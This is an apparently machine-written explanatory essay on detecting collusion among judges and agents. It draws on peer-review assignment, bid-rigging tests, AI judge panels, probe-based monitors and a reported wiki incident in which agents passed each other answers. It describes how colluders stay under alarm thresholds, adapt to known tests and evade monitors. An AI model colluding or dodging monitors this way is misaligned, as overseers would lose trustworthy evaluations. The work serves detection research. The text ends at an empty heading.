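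Judges that coordinate perfectly never trigger the alarm. If the Ash and Birch judges give the same verdict on every answer, no logical argument can rule out that all those verdicts are correct. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) describes this as an asymmetry, since disagreement excludes some possibilities but complete agreement excludes none. Colluders could also disagree on a few unimportant items to look independent, as long as they stay below the threshold.

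Adding a judge from outside the pact can restore the alarm. Suppose the Cedar judge disagrees with both colluders on five of the ten answers. On each of those five, either Cedar is wrong or both colluders are. Judges who are at least 80% accurate make at most two errors each, which would explain only four of the five disagreements, so at least one judge falls short of 80%. The reports are equally consistent with a careless Cedar judge and with a pact between the other two, so the organiser needs other evidence to tell which it is.

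## What does random assignment of graders prevent, and what does it reveal?

An organiser can act against collusion before any reports arrive by assigning graders at random. Random assignment lowers the chance that colluders judge one another's work. It also makes scores easier to interpret, because who judged a candidate no longer depends on the candidate's quality.

Differences in marks in the skating data can't be confidently attributed to the panel, because federations may have sent judges when their skaters were in form. If the organisers had drawn the judges by lot, any difference beyond chance would have come from the panel.

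### Capping the chance of a match

Large conferences usually assign reviewers by computer. The program gives each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, based on the reviewer's past work and bids, and finds the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer can therefore use bids to get a particular paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulates this with data from ICLR 2018. A reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it by bidding for it and against every other paper.

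Their remedy is to limit the probability of each match. Let F(r, p) be the probability that reviewer r gets paper p, S(r, p) their similarity, and Q(r, p) the limit that the organiser sets. The computer looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p), summed over all pairs,

subject to three conditions:

- F(r, p) lies between 0 and Q(r, p) for every pair;
- the F's for each paper add up to the number of reviews it needs;
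- the F's for each reviewer add up to no more than his or her maximum load.

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly even for a large conference. Suppose there are two reviewers and two papers, and each paper needs one review. The first reviewer has a similarity of 0.9 with the first paper and 0.5 with the second, and the second reviewer has the reverse. With no limit, both get their best match and the total similarity is 1.8. With a limit of 70%, the expected total is 2 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 1.56, or 87% of the maximum.

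The organiser then draws an assignment. Drawing each match separately could leave a paper with no reviewer, so Jecmen and colleagues shift probability around a closed loop of reviewers and papers until at least one match becomes certain or impossible, and repeat this until every match is settled. They choose the direction of each shift at random, with odds that preserve the overall probability of each match. In the example, a single shift is enough. It gives both reviewers their best match with probability 70% and swaps their papers with probability 30%.

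On the ICLR data, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, capping the probability of each match at 50% kept 90.8% of the maximum similarity. Review quality may fall by less than similarity does. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studied a small workshop and the 2022 AAAI conference, which had both used randomised assignment. It estimated that randomisation only slightly reduced reviewers' reported expertise and confidence.

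If each reviewer has at most a 50% chance of being assigned a given paper, a reviewer and an author can still make a deal, but the reviewer will fail to get the paper at least half the time. Jecmen and colleagues note that their method does not address reviewers who collude after being assigned each other's papers.

### What the draw reveals

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) shows how randomisation makes scores easier to interpret. For ICML 2026, another AI conference, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a permissive policy on using LLMs and others to a conservative one. The researchers compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. Reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer on average, but the scores hardly differed. If reviewers had chosen their own policy, a difference in scores could have meant that lenient people prefer to use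 LLMs.

When an organiser knows the probability of every match, it can also estimate what would have happened under a different assignment. Saveski and colleagues multiply each review's result by

probability of the match under the other assignment / probability under the actual one.

If a reviewer had a 25% chance of being assigned a paper and would have a 50% chance under the alternative assignment rule, that review counts twice. An organiser could use this weighting to estimate the scores that a suspected ring's papers would have received if no member had been eligible to review them. The method assumes that a reviewer's score doesn't depend on who else reviews the paper, so the estimate would be wrong if the ring had persuaded outside reviewers during the discussion.

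It also can't estimate results for matches that had no chance of occurring. For those, Saveski and colleagues calculate only a range, for instance by assuming that reviewers with similar bids and expertise would write reviews of similar quality.

### Breaking cycles and splitting groups

Another approach is to rule out certain patterns of assignment. If two authors review each other's papers, they form a review cycle of length two. If Ash reviews Birch's paper, Birch reviews Cedar's and Cedar reviews Ash's, the cycle has length three.

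*Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) found that such cycles are common even when nobody is trying to create them. The study assigned ICLR 2018 papers to samples of their authors, with half as many reviewers as papers. With 900 papers, 32% of reviewers in the best-matched assignment belonged to a cycle of length two, and 55% to a cycle of length four or less. Banning cycles of length two reduced total similarity by at most 0.8% on average. Finding the best assignment without cycles is computationally hard, but a faster, approximate method eliminated all cycles up to length four while reducing total similarity by about 3%.

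A ban on cycles of length two doesn't prevent a ring of three in which each member reviews the next. Even a ban on cycles of any length doesn't stop two people from trading favours between conferences, where one reviews the other's paper this year and the other returns the favour elsewhere.

When competitors choose the winners themselves, the organiser can split them into groups. In the simplest version, each of two random groups votes only on the other's members, so nobody can improve their own chances by misreporting. But the best candidates may all end up in the same group. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) addresses this by using the scores each group receives from outsiders to decide how many of its members win.

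Olckers and Walsh point out that randomly dividing graders into groups and discarding votes within each group prevents collusion within a group but not between groups. With two groups, a pair of colluders will be in different groups, and so able to vote for each other, about half the time. With ten groups, this rises to 90%. Using more groups means discarding fewer votes, but it also gives colluders more opportunities.

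Jecmen and colleagues allow at most one reviewer from each group, such as a university, on any paper. In the linear program, the assignment probabilities (F) of a group's members for a paper can add up to no more than 1. With random groups of 15 reviewers in the ICLR data, the rule caused no further loss of similarity. It stops two colleagues from outvoting a third reviewer, but it has no effect on a ring whose members come from different universities.

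### Why no voting rule is safe from pairs

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that no voting rule immune to group manipulation can do much better than choosing winners at random. In its model, each of n participants can support any number of the others, the organiser selects k winners, and participants care only about their own selection. A rule is immune if no group can misreport together in a way that improves every member's chances. The organiser wants to maximise the winners' total support, but no such rule can guarantee more than k/(n − 1) of the maximum, while choosing at random guarantees k/n.

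To prove this, suppose there are 30 participants and one winner. If nobody supports anybody, at least two participants, say Ash and Birch, must each have a chance of winning of at most 1 in 29, because the chances add up to one. Now suppose Ash and Birch support each other. If this improved both their chances, they could gain by faking support, so at least one of them, say Ash, still has a chance of at most 1 in 29. Then suppose Ash withdraws its support for Birch. This can't change Ash's own chance, or Ash could sometimes gain by misreporting alone. Ash is now the only participant with any support, yet its chance of winning is at most 1 in 29, compared with 1 in 30 in a random draw.

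The result holds even if the organiser is worried only about pairs. If the organiser is worried only about individuals, the rule with two random groups guarantees a quarter of the maximum support on average. Versions with more groups come close to the maximum when there are many winners. The theorem covers rules that use only the participants' reports and make no payments, so it doesn't rule out gold labels, outside judges or penalties.

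### Deals between strangers

Penalties are central to *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, a September 2026 paper that models collusion among strangers. In the model, reviewers find partners on public social platforms, bid on each other's papers and promise high scores. Once a reviewer has her partner's paper, however, an inflated review brings her only effort and risk, because her own paper's score depends on what her partner does. With only one conference, neither would keep the promise, so they wouldn't make the deal. Repeated conferences can sustain it, because authors see their own reviews and can drop a partner who cheats.

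Let b be the value of a favour, c the effort of writing a convincing inflated review, e the cost of using a bid on the partner's paper, and ρ the probability that the bid succeeds. Let d be the probability that the conference detects an inflated review, and π the penalty. Finally, δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next conference matters compared with this one. According to the model, a deal can last only if

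d ≤ (δb − c − e/ρ) / π.

With the paper's assumed values, which include a penalty worth five favours, the threshold is 11.3%. In a simulation of 20,000 varied participants, the transition came at 7.9%, because colluders compete for the same papers and are easier to detect when there are more of them. The model implies that raising detection from 3% to 6% would achieve little, while raising it from 6% to 12% could end most deals. But conferences don't publish the data needed to check several of these values, so the existence of a threshold is better supported than its exact value.

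The paper also compared defences in a simulated conference. The most sophisticated colluders bid in a ring and manipulated the similarity scores, and 67.3% of their bids succeeded. Banning cycles of length two reduced the success rate only to 66.5%, while capping the probability of each match at 35% reduced it to 31.1%. The cap kept 96.8% of the match quality for honest reviewers.

Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to police each other. They can't see each other's bids, so a partner who wasn't assigned the paper may have been unlucky or may never have bid. When 31.1% of bids succeed, a faithful partner has about an 11% chance of failing six times in a row. Colluders would have to tolerate seven failures to keep the risk of dropping a faithful partner below 10%. But with the paper's values, a partner who can fail more than five times before being dropped does better by not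 bidding.

### Too few judges to shuffle

Random assignment works best with many independent judges, and AI panels have few. Suppose three of 30 people form a ring, and each paper gets three reviewers drawn at random from the people who didn't write it. Two of the 29 possible reviewers are allies, so the chance of at least one ally is

1 − (27 × 26 × 25) / (29 × 28 × 27) ≈ 0.20.

Now suppose that one model family supplies three of eight available AI judges, all of which favour its candidate. If the organiser draws three judges, the chance of at least one from that family is

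1 − (5 × 4 × 3) / (8 × 7 × 6) ≈ 0.82.

| | Ring of 3 among 30 people | Family with 3 of 8 AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| At least one ally on the panel | 20% | 82% |
| Allies in the majority | 0.7% | 29% |
| Lowest possible limit on every match | 10% | 37.5% |

The last row follows from the linear program. Each candidate's probabilities must add up to three, so with eight judges at least one probability must be 3/8 or more.

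Excluding the candidate's own family prevents direct favouritism but can make a pact between families more effective. If two of the five remaining judges belong to a partner family, at least one of them will be on the panel 90% of the time. Allowing only one judge per family stops a single partner family from forming a majority, but the partner still has a 3/m chance of having a judge on the panel, where m is the number of families other than the candidate's. With four families in total, the partner always has one. With seven, as in Kohli's panel, the chance is 50%, and reducing it to 20% would take 16 families. The nearly identical errors of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 suggest that even models from different developers may not be independent.

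Frequent meetings also make a pact easier to sustain. AI judges don't bid, so e is zero and ρ disappears from the formula above. But that formula compares costs and benefits before the draw. A judge that already has its partner's work faces the risk of a penalty now, while future favours depend on later draws. If favours take no effort, the judge gains by keeping its promise only if

dπ ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × ρ(b − dπ).

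The left side is the expected penalty now, and the right side is the value of the future exchange. If δ is 0.85 and the penalty is worth five favours, the organiser must detect more than 16.5% of favours to break the pact when the partners meet 82% of the time, and more than 10.6% when they meet 20% of the time. This assumes that penalties and future rounds influence the judges, which may not be true of an AI model.

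### Running every judge on every answer

A person can review only a few papers, but an organiser can run any AI judge on any answer. The organiser can therefore observe every pairing directly, including those that Saveski and colleagues would have to estimate or report as a range.

For example, all eight judges could mark every answer, and the organiser could then draw the three whose marks count. Each judge's favours would affect the result only 37.5% of the time, but the organiser would have a record of all of them to test. The main benefit is better evidence, since a family with three judges would still have at least one drawn 82% of the time. If the organiser keeps the draw secret, a judge whose candidate does badly may also not know whether its partner broke a promise or wasn't drawn. Human colluders face the same doubt when a partner's bid seems to have failed.

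A complete set of marks shows how generously the Birch judge scores Ash's candidate, but not why. To test whether that generosity depends on the prospect of a returned favour, the organiser still has to change what the judge is told about Ash's role. Extra pairings also can't make up for a lack of independent families, because if all eight judges overlook the same error, so will every panel drawn from them.

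## What can a test guarantee when colluders know it is being run?

Colluders who know which test an organiser uses may change how they collude instead of stopping. Some companies that bid for public contracts appear to have done this, and economists have worked out what a test can still guarantee when colluders adapt to it.

In a typical procurement auction, each firm submits a sealed bid, and the lowest bidder gets the contract at the price it bid. In a bid-rigging cartel, the firms agree on a winner and the others submit cover bids, which they intend to lose.

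### Two conditions for honest bids

Bajari and Ye, in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, assume that each firm knows its own costs and that the private part of those costs is unrelated to other firms' costs. Honest bids should then meet two conditions. The first is conditional independence, which means that bids should be uncorrelated after controlling for all public information about costs. The second is exchangeability, which means that bids should depend only on costs, not on which firm has them. If two firms swapped cost positions, such as distances from the site, they should also swap bidding behaviour.

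Bajari and Ye tested both conditions on contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They had 450 bids from 138 auctions and fitted the regression

bid / engineer's cost estimate = b₀ + b₁ × distance + b₂ × capacity in use + b₃ × rivals' free capacity + b₄ × rivals' distance + b₅ × past work in the state + auction effect + residual.

Distances are in logarithms, and the rivals' figures are for the nearest rival and the one with the most free capacity. Each of the 11 largest firms has its own b₀ to b₄. To test independence, Bajari and Ye calculated the correlation r between two firms' residuals in the n auctions where both had bid, and converted it into

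z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] × √(n − 3).

If the firms bid independently, z follows a standard normal curve. To test exchangeability, they refitted the regression with b₁ to b₄ forced to be the same for both firms. If S is the sum of squared residuals, the statistic is

F = [(S with shared coefficients − S with separate ones) / 4] / [S with separate ones / (450 − 194)],

where 4 is the number of constraints and 194 the number of coefficients. A large F means that the two firms respond differently to the same costs.

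Of the 23 pairs that had met at least four times, five failed one of the tests at the 5% level.

| Firms | Auctions where both bid | Residual correlation | z for independence | p-value for exchangeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | −0.74 | −3.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 4 | 67 | −0.52 | −4.7 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 5 | 76 | −0.15 | −1.3 | 0.004 |
| 5 and 14 | 10 | −0.70 | −2.3 | 0.06 |
| 6 and 7 | 7 | −0.79 | −2.1 | 0.06 |

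No pair of firms failed both tests. Bajari and Ye set aside the three pairs that rarely bid in the same auctions, which left firms 2 and 4 and firms 2 and 5. The owners of firms 2 and 5 had been punished for rigging bids together in the 1980s. Cover bidding could produce a negative correlation between two firms' bids, since one firm bids high when the other bids low.

But part of the negative correlation comes from the method. The regression has a separate term for every auction, so the residuals in each auction must add up to zero. With three independent bidders whose bids vary equally, this alone gives a correlation of −0.5, about the same as for firms 2 and 4. Bajari and Ye also compared three explanations of the data: honest bidding, a pact between firms 2 and 4, and a pact between firms 2 and 5. Honest bidding received a probability close to one, because either pact implied profit margins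 that industry experts found implausible.

The tests also depend on including the right cost factors. Bajari and Ye's first regression left out past work in the state, and many pairs of bidders failed the test. Contractors who heard about the pattern immediately suggested that the regression was missing familiarity with state regulations.

Collusive bids can also be independent and exchangeable. If every firm in the market works out its honest bid and then submits 1.1 times that amount, both conditions still hold, but the buyer pays 10% more.

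### A cartel that mostly passed

From 1999 to 2005, every road construction firm in the Swiss canton of Ticino belonged to a cartel that rigged every contract. Prices fell by at least a quarter when it ended. In *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, Imhof (2017) applied Bajari and Ye's tests to 778 bids from the cartel period. Every pair of firms was colluding, so every pair should have failed. But the independence test rejected competition for only 11% of pairs, when it would be expected to reject it for 5% of honest ones. The exchangeability test rejected it for 32%.

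The cartel's procedures help explain this. Firms calculated their own bids before a weekly meeting, where the cartel assigned contracts largely according to spare capacity and location, which are the cost factors in the regression. A firm whose bid was lower than the winner's agreed bid then raised its own by some factor. The false bids therefore still reflected each firm's own costs, much as they would if every firm added 10%.

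The share of pairs failing the independence test rose to 69% when Imhof looked only at contracts that one of the two firms had won. But this selection can produce a negative correlation even between honest, independent bids, because in each contract one of the two bids is the lowest of all and the other usually isn't. The 69% is hard to interpret without knowing how many honest pairs would fail the same test.

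Schurter (2023), in *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion*, simulated bidding rings whose members always bid as if they were competing seriously with the firms outside the ring. Against these rings, both tests had power equal to their false positive rate, so a test that flags 5% of honest bidders would flag only 5% of these colluders.

Schurter's alternative relies on a change in competition that the bidders didn't choose, such as the arrival of a new rival. He studied auctions in which buyers bid and the highest bid wins. What an item is worth to a buyer shouldn't depend on how many others want it. In his example, an item is worth at most 1 to a colluder, but an analyst who assumes that the colluder is bidding honestly would infer a maximum of 0.83 when the ring faces one outside rival and 0.93 when it faces two. The two estimates should be the same, so the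 assumption is wrong. Using this approach on timber auctions in British Columbia, Schurter found that four of the most active firms were not bidding competitively. The earlier experiments that changed what a judge was told about the stakes follow the same logic.

### What firms did when they learned of a test

In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) used a test to identify 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. They sent each firm in a random subset a letter explaining the test and that firm's result. Afterwards, the test no longer rejected competition for the firms that had received letters, but it still did for the others.

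The firms had probably not stopped colluding. Neither their prices nor the quality of their proposals changed significantly. More of their bids were above the buyer's maximum price and so could not win, and a different test still found evidence of collusion. An organiser who had relied on the first test would have wrongly concluded that the letters had worked.

### How a test can help a cartel

A badly chosen test can make collusion easier. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) give an example using a common test for sudden jumps in the winning price, which may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. Suppose that two firms have no costs, the maximum price is 1, and each firm values the next contract at 0.4 times the current one. If they share the work at the maximum price, each earns 0.5 per contract, which is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. A firm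 that undercuts its partner earns almost 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Because this is more than 0.83, the cartel can't last without the test.

Suppose a regulator fines every firm in the market if the winning price changes abruptly. If a firm undercuts its cartel partner, it starts a price war, the price collapses, and both firms fail the test. If the fine is large enough, neither firm will undercut the other, so the threat of the fine keeps the cartel together.

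Ortner and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call safe tests. A test is safe if a firm that bids competitively passes with a probability that approaches one as data accumulate. This must hold in every environment the regulator considers possible, even if all the other firms are colluding.

A firm that leaves a cartel and bids honestly from then on will almost certainly pass a safe test, whatever its former partners do. They therefore can't use the threat of the regulator's fine to keep it in the cartel. Ortner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, safe tests create essentially no new ways to collude and cost honest firms almost nothing. In some cases, the tests make collusion impossible.

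A safe test leaves colluders fewer profitable ways to collude, but it is not guaranteed to catch them. If the penalty is large, any cartel that survives will have adapted to pass with high probability, so a pass is weak evidence of honesty.

Ortner and colleagues also assessed Bajari and Ye's tests. Under Bajari and Ye's assumptions, the independence test is safe, because an honest firm talks to nobody and so its bids are unrelated to everyone else's. The exchangeability test is not safe, because an honest firm facing a cartel has different competition than the cartel's members do and will bid differently from them. The cartel could even bid in a way that makes a former member fail the test.

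### Missing bids

The best-known safe test comes from a strange pattern in Japanese procurement auctions, where very few firms won or lost by a tiny margin. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) calculated how far each bid was from the lowest rival bid in about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones.

An honest winner with no close rivals should have asked for more money. Let D(b) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of b, and let c be its cost. If b is its best bid, a higher bid b′ can't earn more on average, so

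(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) × D(b′).

Rearranging gives

b × D(b) − b′ × D(b′) ≥ c × [D(b) − D(b′)] ≥ 0.

The last step holds because costs aren't negative and a higher bid can't improve the chance of winning. An honest firm that raised all its bids by 1% would therefore have to lose about 1% of its wins. If it has won 1,000 auctions, a rival's bid should have been within 1% of its own in about ten of them. If there were no such auctions, the firm could have bid 1% more each time and earned more without losing any of them.

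The argument requires very little knowledge of the market. Firms' costs may be correlated, change over time and be known to their rivals, and the analyst doesn't have to observe any of this. Chassang and colleagues do assume that winning one contract doesn't affect a firm's later costs, and that firms judge their chances correctly on average. The analyst must choose which auctions to include using only information the firm had when it bid. Imhof's selection of contracts by winner would break that rule.

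Because these assumptions are weak, the test has low power. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, the argument about raising bids could not rule out that 87% of bids were honest. Chassang and colleagues got a stronger result by also asking whether firms should have bid less. Cutting bids by 2% would have raised the average firm's share of wins from 23% to 66%. An honest firm might refuse to cut its bids if its profit margin were tiny, but a tiny margin would make raising them even more attractive. With the added assumption that firms charge at least 2.5% more than their costs, at most 40% of the bids could have been honest.

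The test revealed less elsewhere. Chassang and colleagues applied it to the 30 most active firms in each dataset. For 12 of the city firms and six of the national ones, the results were consistent with every bid being honest. Even for the most suspicious firm, up to 71% of bids could have been honest. A failure shows only that a firm was not bidding competitively, which could be because it misjudged its rivals rather than because it colluded.

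Some robust tests do better when the analyst knows more about the bidders. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that when two honest bids are almost equal, either firm is about equally likely to have won. Firms that barely won should therefore resemble firms that barely lost. In Ohio school milk auctions, dairies accused of collusion had agreed not to undercut whichever of them already held the contract. Narrow winners among these dairies were significantly more likely than narrow losers to be existing suppliers. The difference was not significant among dairies not accused of collusion, although that sample was more than ten times as large.

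### Which condition is safe for AI judges?

For judges, conditional independence means that their scores should be uncorrelated after the organiser adjusts for the quality of each answer and each judge's leniency and usual preference for each candidate. The organiser must not estimate quality from a small panel's own scores, because with three judges that would produce the same built-in correlation of −0.5 as in the road auctions.

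Even with a good measure of quality, this test isn't safe for AI judges. Honest firms' private costs may be unrelated, but honest models share so many mistakes that every pair in Kohli's panel would fail. A judge that left a pact could still fail because it shares its former partner's blind spots, so if failing carries a penalty that matters to the judge, it has less reason to leave. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but no threshold is certain to be higher than the correlation between two honest models.

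Exchangeability is a better starting point if the organiser compares each judge only with itself. Here, exchangeability means that a judge's scores stay the same when only the candidate's identity changes. To test this, the organiser has the judge mark identical answers under different candidates' names, in separate sessions. A blind spot affects both scores for an answer equally, so it cancels out. Other judges can't make an honest judge fail, because the test doesn't use their scores.

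Suppose that a judge marks N answers pass or fail, once under Ash's name and once under Birch's. If the name makes no difference, the chance that its pass rate is higher under Ash's name by at least d is no more than

exp(−Nd² / 2).

With a margin of ten percentage points, the false positive rate is below 0.7% for 1,000 answers and below 0.005% for 2,000. It approaches zero as the number of answers grows, as a safe test requires. The margin again reduces the test's power. A judge that passes 12 extra answers in every 100 because they carry Ash's name will fail the test given enough answers, but one that passes four extra will almost always go undetected. The organiser can choose a smaller margin, but halving it quadruples the number of answers needed for the same guarantee.

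The guarantee covers only judges that ignore names. A judge that favours Ash would fail the test even if it had made no pact. An honest judge might also fail because it reasons that a strong candidate's answer is more likely to be right. The organiser therefore has to tell judges to mark only the content, and then treat any use of names as a breach of that rule.

Spot checks can also be safe if the organiser knows how often honest judges err on the checked items, because the checks don't use other judges' reports. The alarms based on disagreement aren't safe in this sense, because a partner's errors can put an accurate judge in a flagged pair.

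Unsafe tests can still help an organiser decide which judges to investigate. Ortner and colleagues show that if a firm is flagged only when it fails both a safe test and some other test, the combined test is also safe. An organiser could use correlated scores to identify suspicious judges, then act only against those whose scores also change with the candidate's name.

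## How well do detectors work on AI agents known to have colluded?

The best way to measure a detector's power is to test it on cases where it is already known whether the agents colluded. Researchers can create such cases by telling some AI agents to collude, and they can also use a few recorded incidents.

### Dividing up the work

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents shared tasks, including moving patients between hospital departments and dividing up software jobs. In the software task, each agent picks one job. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs covered, and falls with their cost and with duplicate picks. Because each agent also gets credit for its own part, two agents can do well at the others' expense by taking the best jobs.

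To detect this, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They then compared the two suspected agents with the rest of the team:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

If each member of the pair could have earned one more point and the others four more, the advantage is 3. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. This LLM judge served as a detector and was not itself a suspect.

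The researchers ran 19 models with and without a private channel between two of the agents. When the pair was told to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 15. When the pair had the channel but was not told to do this, its advantage rose in 11 models and the judge's score rose by at least one point in only two.

An unprompted gain in 11 of the 19 models (57.89%) is weak evidence of collusion, because about half of the models would show some gain by chance. A fair coin gives 11 or more heads in 19 tosses about a third of the time, but 15 or more only about 1% of the time. The average unprompted gain was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The gain was significant in a follow-up with more runs of GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers had chosen that model because its gain was already high.

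The judge's average score rose by 0.51 points without instructions. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as attempted collusion. Some of the increase could instead be false alarms, since the agents now had a private channel and one of the judge's three prompts listed secrecy as a sign of strong collusion.

Three people also rated 36 of the conversations on the same three questions as the judge. The table shows how closely the judge's ranking and one rater's ranking each matched the consensus of the other two raters. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

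| Question | Judge | Third human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Did collusion occur? | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did agents try to tamper with others' decisions? | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Did agents plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate others? | 0.57 | 0.53 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but 36 conversations are too few to rule out that the judge is considerably worse than a person on the second question. The researchers also chose equal numbers of conversations with low, medium and high scores, a mix that is easier to rank than a typical set.

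### When 0.99 means nothing

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested detectors on simulated committees of three to eight agents, which discuss a case for four rounds and then vote for one of two options. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders have private instructions to push the other, called the target. The main test set had 1,000 attempts at collusion, of which 412 succeeded, meaning that every colluder voted for the target. It also had 1,900 committees without collusion, including some in which agents received the instructions and refused.

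One of the study's two main measures is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding committee a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The other measure is recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of colluding committees the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag only one honest committee in 100.

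A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no colluding committees when few false alarms are acceptable. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 honest committees score higher than every colluding committee, and the other 970 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.97, but an organiser who can accept only ten false alarms has to set the threshold above every colluding committee's score, so recall is zero.

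AUROC is also misleading if the detector can see the outcome that defines success, a problem that Mohsin and Rahman call outcome leakage. After the vote, a rule that flags any committee with a vote for the target has an AUROC of 0.990, because successful colluders vote for the target by definition and honest committees rarely do. Before the vote, the rule detects no collusion. Two LLM judges that read the discussion had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Some of that drop may occur because the test before the vote also counts failed attempts.

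An organiser of AI judges normally has the finished marks, so a detector can reasonably use them. But honest AI judges pass wrong answers far more often than these honest committees chose the target. Mohsin and Rahman's second task is closer to grading, because a board of agents decides whether to approve a flawed software change. Honest boards sometimes approved it too. The vote rule still had an AUROC of 0.98, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate was only 15%.

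The table gives results for the committees before the vote. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while writing.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Vote rule | – | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 0.67 | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 0.67 | 25% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.68 | 20% |
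| Probe trained by an earlier published method | 0.78 | 6% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 0.91 | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 0.99 | 86% |

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high if collusion is rare. If 100 of 10,000 committees collude, the Mistral judge would flag 25 of them along with 99 honest ones, so about four out of five flags would be false. With the best probe, slightly more than half would be false.

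Detectors that read only the discussion had little evidence to use, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that took as input the option each agent had publicly supported in every round. It caught only 5% of attempts, but 36% in the software task.

### Following orders or choosing to collude?

In most of these experiments the colluders had instructions to misbehave, as did the deceptive models in the peer prediction experiment described earlier. A detector may therefore learn to recognise the instructions instead of the collusion.

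Mohsin and Rahman tested whether detectors could distinguish colluders from agents that refused to collude. The probe trained by the earlier method did not distinguish them, with an AUROC of 0.46. Their rebuilt version of a second published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the models' input and scored the same messages again. In the software task, it fell to 0.75. Part of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input.

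Another probe was trained on agents that all received the same instructions and decided for themselves whether to collude. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instructions, so the activations contain some information about the decision. But at a 1% false positive rate, this probe catches fewer than half of attempts, and training it on more examples did not help.

AI judges may learn to collude through training, without any instruction that a probe could detect. To imitate this, Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on the replies of earlier colluders and then gave them honest instructions. The best probe again ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). At its original threshold, it flagged every group that contained them, but also 21–28% of the honest groups. The probe trained on agents' choices flagged no honest groups, but it flagged only 14% of the colluding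 ones.

The best probe did no better than chance on another team's recordings of agents that had colluded without being told to. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly. The probe's recall on the committees fell from 87% to 55% when the agents knew about the monitoring and the colluders were told to evade it. Organisers can't use probes on models whose developers don't give access to the activations.

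### The Collusion Wiki

Recorded incidents avoid the problem of artificial instructions but are harder to analyse. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) studied an incident that a group called the Nightingale Collective made public in September 2026. Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models found a small German wiki while doing web research tasks. Over about six weeks they posted roughly 18,000 times, often giving one another the answers to timed questions, while a volunteer moderator deleted their pages by hand.

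Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict. His first permutation test indicated that they did, with a p-value of 0.0005, but the result was circular because he had kept only the pairs of edits made by different agents before shuffling the agents' names.

For example, suppose Ash edits a page twice and Birch then edits it once. Two of the three pairs of edits join different agents. If the analyst keeps only those two pairs, both join different agents in the real data. Shuffling the names can never raise that count, and in two of the three possible arrangements it falls to one, because both of Ash's edits land in the same pair. The real data therefore look extreme. If the analyst keeps all three pairs, the count is two in every arrangement, so the real data no longer look extreme.

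In Murtuza's first test, all 2,286,667 pairs joined different agents, so no shuffle could exceed the real count. The p-value was 1/2,001, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. An organiser would make the same mistake by selecting the items that two judges both wrongly passed and then testing whether their errors overlap on those items.

The corrected test used pairs chosen without regard to who made the edits, and excluded the busiest general pages and agents with fewer than five edits. Of 27,162 pairs, 88.6% were between different agents. This was a significantly smaller share than expected from the shuffles (p ≈ 0.001), because agents tended to edit the same page several times in a row.

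A test of timing alone would have missed agents that were openly passing on answers, though Murtuza cautions that his timing test has limited power with 606 agents. His first search for language typical of these exchanges used general words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 revisions. After reading a sample of the posts and adding the agents' own vocabulary, he found such language in 4,320 of 13,692 revisions, or 32%.

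### Cheating without a deal

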